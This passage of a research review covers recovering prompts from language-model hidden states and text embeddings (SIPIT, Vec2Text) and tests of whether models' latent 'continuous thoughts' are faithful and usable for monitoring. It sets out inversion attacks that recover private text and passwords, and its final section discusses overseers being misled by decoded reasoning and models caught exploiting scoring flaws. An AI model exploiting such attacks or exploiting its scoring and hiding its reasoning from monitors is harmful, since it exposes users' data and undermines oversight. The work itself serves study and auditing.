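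The table shows greater separation between prompts in deeper layers, but Von Strauss found that much of the increase comes from the vectors getting longer. When divided by the vectors' average length, the separation stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. In the hardest cases, each changed token also tended to move the last hidden state less in longer prompts, which leaves a decoder less room for error.

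### SIPIT: one token at a time

Each state belongs to one prompt, but we still need a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this using the model's weights and the hidden states of *all* the tokens at some layer. Such states could leak from a server's cache, for example.

Suppose the prompt is "Ann has child Bob" and each word is one token. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. That token must be "Ann". SIPIT then tries "Ann" followed by each candidate for the second token, and so on. The vocabulary and the model's weights together serve as a codebook.

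With $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the search takes at most $T|V|$ attempts. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million attempts. With only the last state, an exhaustive search might have to try about $10^{94}$ prompts.

SIPIT rarely needs the full number of attempts. It replaces the unknown token's vector with one it can adjust freely, uses gradients to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the target, and tries the tokens nearest to the adjusted vector first. It recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long and 10 of them random token strings, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes per prompt.

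SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts exactly in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. Llama took about nine minutes per prompt, although SIPIT tried only about 270 tokens at each position, or 0.21% of the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues count the exact recovery as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. But if the same rounded model produced the hidden states and checked the guesses, the rounding created no mismatch for SIPIT to tolerate.

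The theorem is about the last state, but SIPIT needs all of them, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover a model's hidden instructions from a collection of its answers, and there is a similar gap between their theory and their results. They prove that, under mild conditions, unlimited data would identify the exact instructions, but their search recovered instructions with a similar meaning. For example, "You love cats" came back as a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

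### Where a gradient search fails

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower variant of this search on GPT-2. SIPIT checks real tokens throughout its search, while this variant adjusts the free vector for hundreds of steps before checking any. It then tests the nearest tokens in order and keeps the first that reproduces the hidden state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token.

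They tested it on the first ten tokens of web pages:

| Setting | Steps per token | Tokens it may test | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The fast setting recovered only 10% of prompts from Wikipedia. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gain from 66.9% to 97.5% to testing more tokens, but the number of steps also doubled. Recovery was already 84% with 2,000 steps and 2,000 tokens, so both changes helped. The best setting may test a fifth of the whole vocabulary at each position, which makes it partly a brute-force search. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything in 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting took 30.6 seconds and recovered 96%.

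The most common errors involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors of such tokens lie close together, so a small error makes the search pick a neighbouring token. They conclude that names and technical terms are easier to recover than common words. That may be right, but they report error counts rather than error rates, and common words would produce many errors even if they were no harder to recover, because they appear more often.

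Their most useful finding is that a recovered prompt can be checked without the original. After choosing a token, the decoder runs it through the model and compares the resulting state with the target state. The total mismatch over a whole prompt was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for those with an error, so an attacker or auditor can tell whether the recovery succeeded.

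### One vector for a whole text

Search engines and databases usually store a single vector for each text. Recovering the text from this vector is harder than recovering it from hidden states, because the decoder can't check one token at a time. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered up to 70% of the input tokens from such vectors, according to *LAGO* (2025). The big advance was Vec2Text, which John Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

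Vec2Text trains one network to guess the text from its vector and another to correct the guess. The second network receives the current guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. Repeating this brings the guess's vector closer to the target.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, which also lists the original results. In the original tests on 32-token texts with an embedding model called GTR, the first guess was never exactly right. Twenty rounds of correction recovered 40.2% of the texts exactly, and 50 rounds with several guesses in parallel recovered 92%. Seputis and colleagues got 94% with the same trained networks. The vectors therefore contained enough information to recover most of the texts, even though the first guesses failed.

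With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for 32-token texts to 8.0% for texts of about 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the 8.0% figure but couldn't repeat the 60.9% result because the network trained for short texts was not public. They also tested leaked passwords, which have little meaning for a language model to use. Vec2Text recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from the OpenAI vectors, and none from the GTR vectors.

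The most recent results are for newer commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, which took about 61 hours for each on five graphics processors. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind, and counted a match if only capitals or spacing differed:

| Kind of text | GTR | OpenAI | Mistral |
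|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 92%, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed only one guess. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health questions did best partly because many start with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". A decoder could guess these from its knowledge of English. Without a test in which the decoder received the wrong vector or none, we can't tell how much of each text came from the vector. Most of the other reconstructions of ordinary prose resembled the originals, but they didn't measure how often the decoder recovered names or numbers.

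Other recent methods need less training. ZSinvert (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, 2025) recovers the key meaning of a text and works with any text-embedding model without training a new decoder for it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two more methods. ALGEN learns a linear map from the unknown model's space into one for which the attacker already has a decoder. Zero2Text has a language model propose sentences and learns how to score them during the search. Every attack the paper covers requires either access to the embedding model or a set of texts paired with their vectors. These correspond to the codebook, except that an attacker with access to the model can encode any text instead of looking it up in a finite table.

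The weaker results may not be due to lost information. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes the map from texts to single vectors as not one-to-one, because the model pools the vectors of all the tokens, for example by averaging them. Averaging arbitrary vectors does lose information, but so does layer normalisation, and Transformers still give different prompts different states. A pooled vector could likewise be different for every text. The theorem doesn't settle whether it is for the many embedding models that aren't decoder-only. Vec2Text's failures don't settle it either, because failing to recover a text doesn't show that another text has the same vector.

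### Rounding and noise

*Quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits, and its effect depends on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the models' weights and found no collisions at 8 or 4 bits. They state that the rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between final states. Their figures support that for all three models at 8 bits, but for only one at 4 bits.

Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, which is closer to what a decoder would face if someone stored them compactly. At 8 bits, there were still no collisions among the sampled prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. No decoder can distinguish the two prompts in such a pair using only their rounded last states. The largest number in each layer set the step size for all the others, so a less crude 4-bit format might cause fewer collisions.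 States remain distinguishable as long as rounding moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

For single vectors, even rounding to 8 bits seriously weakened Vec2Text. Seputis and colleagues found that on one collection of arguments, the overlap in wording between the original and recovered texts fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale, while the vectors remained just as useful for search. On a collection of short questions, the overlap fell less, from 35.9 to 27.3. Adding the right amount of random noise also disrupted recovery while leaving search largely intact.

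These defences may be weaker than they look. Seputis and colleagues used decoders trained on unrounded vectors, but an attacker could train a new one on rounded vectors. Von Strauss found that 8-bit rounding rarely makes two hidden states identical. If the same is true of these vectors, most of the information is still there, and a better decoder could recover it.

### A cipher is injective too

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity matters for transparency and interpretability. The best argument for this is that, for the idealised model, the theorem rules out a common excuse for failing to find part of the prompt in a hidden state, namely that the model discarded it. A researcher who can't find it should therefore look for a better decoder.

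Exact recovery could also help with audits, because someone with the weights and a stored record of all the hidden states could establish what text a system had received, including instructions that its operator had not disclosed. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection rules should treat them like the text itself. SIPIT's results justify treating them this way in systems that keep the states of every token.

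But recovering the input doesn't show what the model does with it. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with a different one is also injective. Anyone with the key can recover the message exactly, but they need more than the key to work out what the message means or how its recipient will act on it. The theorem also applies to an untrained Transformer with random weights, so injectivity doesn't distinguish a model that reasons well from one that produces nonsense.

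Finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model used it; causal tests are needed for that. Nikolaou and colleagues added "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The next word is "dog" in every case, yet the last-token states all remained distinct. The model had kept traces of the passages that made no difference to its answer.

The comparison with a cipher is unfair in one respect, because good ciphers make similar messages look unrelated, whereas the closest hidden states came from nearly identical prompts. Hidden states can also have structure that people can read and edit, as McCoy and colleagues found when they moved "polite" from one noun to another. But the evidence for that structure comes from experiments like theirs, and the injectivity theorem would hold even if the structure were absent.

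Recovering a prompt also doesn't recover what the model has learned. Suppose the prompt is "Ann is Bob's mother. Bob is Cara's father. Who is Cara's grandmother?" SIPIT can recover these sentences word for word, but not the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If the model has learned the rule, the rule is stored in its weights. The hidden states of a model that had never learned the rule would be just as easy to invert.

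Nikolaou and colleagues make the same distinction in response to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data. They say this argument concerns training data and doesn't cover the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt. Their theorem holds the weights fixed and varies the prompt, so it doesn't show that different training texts lead to different weights, or that anyone could recover the facts in those texts from the weights. A model's weights also don't have a unique meaning neuron by neuron. Von Strauss notes that reordering the neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but doesn't change any hidden state.

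## Decodable content and transparent reasoning

SIPIT can recover the question "Who is Cara's grandmother?" from a model's hidden states, but the question doesn't show how the model arrived at "Ann". Suppose a researcher also decodes "Bob" from a vector partway through the computation. It is tempting to conclude that the model first worked out who Cara's father is and then who his mother is. That conclusion combines four separate claims:

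1. The ends are readable: we can decode the first vector into the question and the last into "Ann".
2. The steps are readable: we can also decode every vector in between, such as one for "Cara's father is Bob".
3. The steps are valid: each decoded statement follows from the prompt and the earlier statements.
4. The steps are used: the decoded content causes the answer. If we changed "Bob" to "Dan" in the middle vector, the model would name Dan's mother.

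Whether a decoded reasoning step is readable depends on the decoder, and whether it is valid depends on logic. A readable step is not necessarily valid, and the network may not use a step even if it is valid. Establishing that the network uses a step usually takes an intervention, such as altering the step's embedding and checking whether the output changes.

### Making sentences passive without unpacking them

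A network's inputs and outputs can be readable even when nothing between them is. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) uses a 1990 experiment to argue against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a network can process structure only if its codes contain explicit tokens of their parts.

Chalmers used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five possible fillers each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The experiment had two stages:

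1. An encoder learned to compress three vectors of 13 numbers into one vector of 13 numbers, and a decoder learned to reverse this. For nested phrases, the encoder compressed the inner phrase first and then used the result as an input. The decoder recovered all 250 sentences correctly.
2. A second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, learned to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive form. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences.

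All 50 outputs decoded to the right passive sentence. Accuracy was also 100% on the reverse task, from passive to active. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs could not have done this.

Chalmers concludes that the second network works on the whole code directly, without extracting the names. The experiment has no separate unpacking stage, but the hidden layer is as large as the code, so it could in principle separate the names and put them back together. Settling this would require studying the hidden layer. The test was also fairly easy. The encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, and the training set contained 75 of the 125 pairs, so every filler almost certainly appeared there in its usual slot.

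Tensor products show more clearly that a network can rearrange a structure without unpacking it. The table $T$ for "Ann has child Bob" used the role vectors (1, 0) for parent and (1, 1) for child. The following matrix turns each role vector into the other:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad TP=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unbinding the parent from the new table gives (0, 1, 3), which is Bob, and unbinding the child gives (1, 2, 0), which is Ann. One multiplication has swapped the roles without computing either person's vector separately, and the same matrix works for any two people.

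The new table means "Bob has child Ann", which doesn't follow from "Ann has child Bob". The process has only these two vectors and both decode exactly, so all of it is readable even though its only step is invalid.

### Answers by containment and answers by search

A program can also reach a valid conclusion from an embedding without deriving it step by step. Suppose a strongly faithful embedding gives Mother the interval from 5 to 6, Parent 4 to 8 and Person 0 to 10. To check that every Mother is a Person, a program compares the ends of the Mother and Person intervals. A reasoner might derive this from the facts that every Mother is a Parent and every Parent is a Person, but the program never uses the Parent interval.

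The answer is right, but it comes with no derivation to inspect. A user can decode the axioms and give them to a reasoner, which can prove the conclusion but can't show how the program reached it. Extracted rules have the same limitation. Even if they are sound and complete, and so derive exactly the facts that a model predicts, the model might not apply them one after another.

Questions with several steps make the difference easier to see. Take "Who has a father whose mother is Ann?" Query2Box, which Ren, Hu and Leskovec introduced in 2020, represents each step of such a question as a box. It starts from Ann's point, and each relation shifts the box and widens it. On the family's number line, let motherOf shift by −3, let fatherOf shift by −5, and let each add 0.5 on both sides:

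| Step | Box | Who is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | Ann |
| Apply motherOf | 2.5 to 3.5 | Bob, and the cousin Dan at 3.2 |
| Apply fatherOf | −3 to −1 | Cara |

A reader can decode the middle box into a set of candidates, "Bob or Dan", and the route through Bob is valid. But the program computes the last box from the middle box without looking up who is in it, so Bob's vector plays no part in producing this answer. If we deleted the vector after training, the boxes would be the same and the answer would still be Cara.

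Continuous Query Decomposition, a method that Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues published in 2021, does use the individuals it names. It splits the question into single facts and has a link-prediction model such as ComplEx score each one. Suppose the scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows:

| Person in the middle | motherOf(Ann, person) | fatherOf(person, Cara) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
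| Bob | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The program gives Cara a score of 0.72 and can name Bob as the reason. If we remove Bob from the candidates, Cara's score falls to 0.18, so the named step affects the result.

That doesn't make the step true. If the link predictor wrongly gave Dan high scores, the program would correctly name Dan as the source of its answer, but the answer would be poorly founded. The score for each fact is also a sum over hundreds of coordinates, with no steps to read. Another version of the method lets the person in the middle be any vector that gives a high score, even if it doesn't represent an actual person.

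### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

The intermediate steps in most networks are unlabeled, so researchers train probes to look for them. Suppose a probe reads "Bob" from the middle vector with high accuracy. The network may have computed that Cara's father is Bob and used the result. It may instead have stored "Bob" without using it. Or the vector may contain only "Cara", and the probe may have learned during its own training that her father is Bob.

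Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect probes whose accuracy comes largely from their own learning. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its 97% is little evidence of what the vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

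Knowledge-base embeddings are vulnerable to the same problem. In $N$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of $N+1$ points in general position. If 300 individuals had 300-dimensional vectors, a probe could therefore "find" a concept that had been assigned to them at random. Testing the probe on other individuals would expose this. In text, however, the same words occur in training and test data, so memorised labels still give correct answers on the test data, which is why the control task is necessary.

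A selective probe shows that information is present in an accessible form, but the network may still ignore it. One way to check is to remove the information. In *amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2021, a linear probe first finds a direction $\mathbf{w}$ that reveals a property. The next step removes that direction from the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

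Elazar and colleagues trained probes to predict a property from a model's internal representations, removing the information each probe used until new probes did no better than guessing. They then ran the rest of the network on what was left. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

Removal has its own weaknesses. It can damage other information that lies in the same directions, so a fair test also removes the same number of random directions. It can also leave a copy that only a nonlinear probe would find. Finally, the network may be able to compute the answer another way. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes this last problem in models that process an image and then compute intermediate vectors. These vectors can be highly informative but unnecessary,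 because the model can use the image again.

Replacing content is a more specific test than removing it. If we replace "Bob" with "Dan", the answer should change to Dan's mother, whereas if we remove "Bob", we can predict only that something will get worse. Pushing a hidden state along a direction is also less informative when we haven't predicted the result. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates a direction's capacity to change the output from how well its effect matches the concept. A large change in the output therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction for the concept a probe found there.

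### Language models that reason in hidden vectors

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, a practice called *chain of thought*. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, replaced the written steps with vectors. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. They call each of these vectors a *continuous thought*.

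Training starts with ordinary written reasoning. In each later stage, thought vectors replace one more written step, until only the answer remains in words. The loss rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text, so a thought vector doesn't have to encode the step it replaces.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. A puzzle lists statements about invented categories, in the style of "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find a chain of them that links an individual to the right category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

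| Method | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Pause tokens, trained like Coconut | 96.6 | 24.1 |

To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, after one thought, the model gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable category was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. They concluded that the thoughts keep several branches open at once and then narrow them down, much like a breadth-first search.

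The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. In that version, the model gets a fixed pause token in place of each thought, so it can't feed a result back as the next input. It did almost as well as Coconut on the puzzles, where the search was supposed to take place, but scored ten percentage points lower on arithmetic.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) applied the same readout to both versions and found that the search-like pattern also appeared with pause tokens. When they disrupted the order of Coconut's training stages, the pattern reversed, even though the model still fed its vectors back. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search.

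They ran a similar check on CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in vectors alongside a version that writes its steps. Earlier work had decoded intermediate results of arithmetic problems from CODI's thoughts and described them as a scratchpad. The version with pause tokens contained such results even more often. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

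### Deleting the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then tested whether the models needed their thoughts, by making them answer without any. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without thoughts:

| Model | Puzzles: with, without | Arithmetic: with, without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0, 97.8 | 35.7, 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0, 80.0 | 41.8, 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4, 95.6 | 26.4, 21.4 |
| Coconut, disrupted training order | 96.0, 91.8 | 30.8, 39.1 |

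On the puzzles, Coconut's thoughts decode into sensible next steps, but the model does just as well without them. On arithmetic, it loses most of its accuracy when they are removed. Oddly, the model in the bottom row got better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Perhaps its mixed training had preserved its tendency to write out steps, and it went back to doing so once the thoughts were removed.

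In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached the same conclusion about the puzzles. They stopped the reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. On logic problems, Coconut and CODI usually gave the same answer without any of their latent thoughts, while comparable models that write their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On the puzzles, the versions trained with Coconut did equally well with latent thoughts and with no reasoning. The earlier advantage over answer-only models therefore probably came from the training, which had included correct reasoning steps.

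Deletion can mislead in either direction, though. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may use its thoughts when it has them and switch to another route when it doesn't, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the thoughts were unused. A large drop doesn't show that their content mattered. *CALR* (2026) tested a model whose training had compressed images of written reasoning into vectors. Deleting or randomising these vectors reduced accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 0.42, and using the same constant vector for every problem left it at 0.43. The model needed familiar vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to come from the problem it was solving.

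### Swapping and copying the thoughts

Swapping thoughts between questions keeps the vectors in place and changes only their content. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Llama 3 8B trained with Coconut, accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across four models, swapping thoughts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, while swapping written reasoning lowered it by 19 to 50 points.

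These models learned to use thoughts on a logic dataset, not on MMLU questions, so they may never have learned to produce useful thoughts for MMLU. The result shows that a model can answer without using its thoughts, but not that it does so on every task.

Aswal and colleagues used a more informative version of the swap on the tasks their models had trained on. They ran a model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output by

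$$\text{IE}=1-\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where each KL measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ from those in the first run. A value of 1 means that copying restored the output completely, and 0 means that it had no effect.

On the puzzles, copying thoughts restored nothing, whereas copying the prompt's states worked well. On arithmetic, copying all of Coconut's or CODI's thoughts restored more of the original output than copying anything else, so those thoughts contained information about the particular problem, and the models used it. This is much better evidence than the drop after deletion, although it doesn't show which part of the vectors mattered.

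Aswal and colleagues also identified the directions in each thought to which the answer was most sensitive. On the puzzles, deleting these directions made no difference, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that even a thought the model can do without has some influence. But they amplified the directions up to a hundredfold, and a vector that can change an answer under those conditions may have no effect on it in normal use.

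Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take a much more favourable view. They found that a linear map could turn thoughts into close approximations of the hidden states for written steps, and that small edits could steer the answer. They describe the thoughts as faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps. Their interventions changed the answer this often:

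| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Edit an early thought towards the answer | 21.5% to 24.1% |
| Replace all thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0% |

The edits show that the vectors can affect the answer. But Chang and colleagues chose the direction of each edit for its effect on the answer, so an edit's success doesn't show that the model normally uses the decoded steps. The replacements come closer to testing that, and they changed very little. Chang and colleagues still count them as transferring a plan, because they moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But if the model could only move towards or away from that answer, 48.3% is no better than chance. A faithful encoding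 of the reasoning should have had an effect much more like that of the written steps.

Model strength may explain part of the disagreement with Aswal and colleagues, whose main experiments used GPT-2. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero and found that stronger models changed their answers less often. In several models, removing a single thought changed 10% to 20% or more of the arithmetic answers. For common-sense questions, the figure mostly stayed below 10%.

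Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affects the answer readable at later steps. In written reasoning, influence mostly passes from each step to the next. With thoughts, it often skips several steps, and in Coconut it frequently goes from an early thought straight to the last. A reader who decodes six thoughts and arranges them as a six-line derivation may therefore be wrong about which lines depend on which, even if every line is correct.

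### Reading arithmetic from the thoughts

Arithmetic is the best case for decoding, because there the models' answers do depend on their thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read each thought with the model's own output layer, which normally turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next word. This method avoids using a trained probe, which could have learned to do the arithmetic itself.

One problem is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crossword puzzles at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order, each as the most likely word at some position. To search for such calculations automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe worked backwards from the correct answer. They looked for the inputs to each step among the ten most likely words at earlier positions or in the question.

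They found a complete correct calculation for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. As a control, they ran five searches for calculations taken from other problems. Even the most successful of these found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method doesn't simply find any calculation it is used to search for. But when they stopped counting numbers from the question, the original search's success rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Those models' thoughts contained mainly intermediate results, so the reader has to work out where each one came from.

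When the models answered incorrectly, the correct calculation could still be decoded in 24% to 36% of cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that a wrong calculation was more prominent in these cases. Decoded steps can therefore be readable and valid even when the model's answer contradicts them.

This search requires knowing the correct calculation in advance, but a second method does not. It lists sums and products that could have produced each decoded number and tests them by editing the question. For example, if 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the decoded number to 40. For Coconut with GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a full calculation for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

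Editing the question can change the decoded number and the answer separately, so both can be right without one causing the other. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models use the calculations. But their results, together with the copying experiment, make it likely that small models use information in their arithmetic thoughts. To test whether the model uses the decoded 30, someone would have to change it to 40 inside the thought, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the answer rises from 70 to 80.

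Readability also depends on the training data. *KaVa* (2025) reports that thoughts were easy to read after training on reasoning written as equations, but not after training on the same kind of reasoning in ordinary sentences. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success may come from training on correct reasoning steps, and that models that learn to reason in vectors without such examples may be much harder to read.

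Some newer methods include a decoder from the start. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) presents a model whose thoughts decode into written reasoning. The results are encouraging, although the decoded reasoning contained all the correct intermediate results in the right order for only about half of the questions. The models it was compared with did this less often. In pairs of examples that differed in an intermediate value, the decoded reasoning usually contained the right value for each, and the model's answer agreed with that reasoning far more often than in the other models.

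### Audit, correction and false assurance

Decoding can be useful even when it doesn't explain an answer. If someone decodes "Ann is Male" and "Ann is Female" from an embedding, along with the axiom that nobody is both, a reasoner can detect the contradiction. This shows that the stored knowledge is wrong, whichever answers depend on it. An auditor can also check a decoded list of facts for private or outdated information, but can only rule it out if the decoder returns everything that is stored.

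In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano argue that symbolic explanations such as rules and decision trees suit legal duties of transparency for decisions that affect people, because people can follow and record these explanations. They reviewed 273 studies of such explanations for neural networks. The studies evaluated their methods in very different ways, and few tested them with human users. Measuring at scale whether an explanation gives the real cause of a decision remains an open problem.

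An explanation can be a useful warning even when it is unclear whether it describes what caused the model's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method found calculations much less often for wrong answers than for right ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut with GPT-2. A missing calculation is therefore a reason to check the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compare this with written chains of thought, which don't always reflect how a model reached its answer but have still helped people catch models exploiting flaws in their scoring.

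Readers may trust decoded steps too much. Aswal and colleagues call this "false interpretability" and consider it a risk in addition to opacity, because people may monitor the wrong features and miss the computation that produces harmful behaviour. An auditor who decoded Coconut's thoughts on the logic puzzles would see plausible steps towards the right answer and might therefore approve the model, although it answers just as well without them. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), which presents another model with decodable thoughts, reports that the decoded reasoning is occasionally correct when the model's own answer is wrong, so someone who read only the reasoning would see no sign of the error.

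So decoding is enough to check what a model has stored, but relying on decoded reasoning also requires causal tests. The tests have to cover the task in question, since the same training method produced thoughts that mattered for arithmetic but not for logic puzzles.

Correcting a decoded step can test whether the model uses the decoded content. Suppose the middle vector decodes to "Cara's father is Bob", but according to the records her father is Dan. An engineer changes the name, re-encodes the statement and lets the model continue. If it now names Dan's mother, the model evidently uses that content. If it still answers "Ann", the correction has changed the explanation but not the reasoning.
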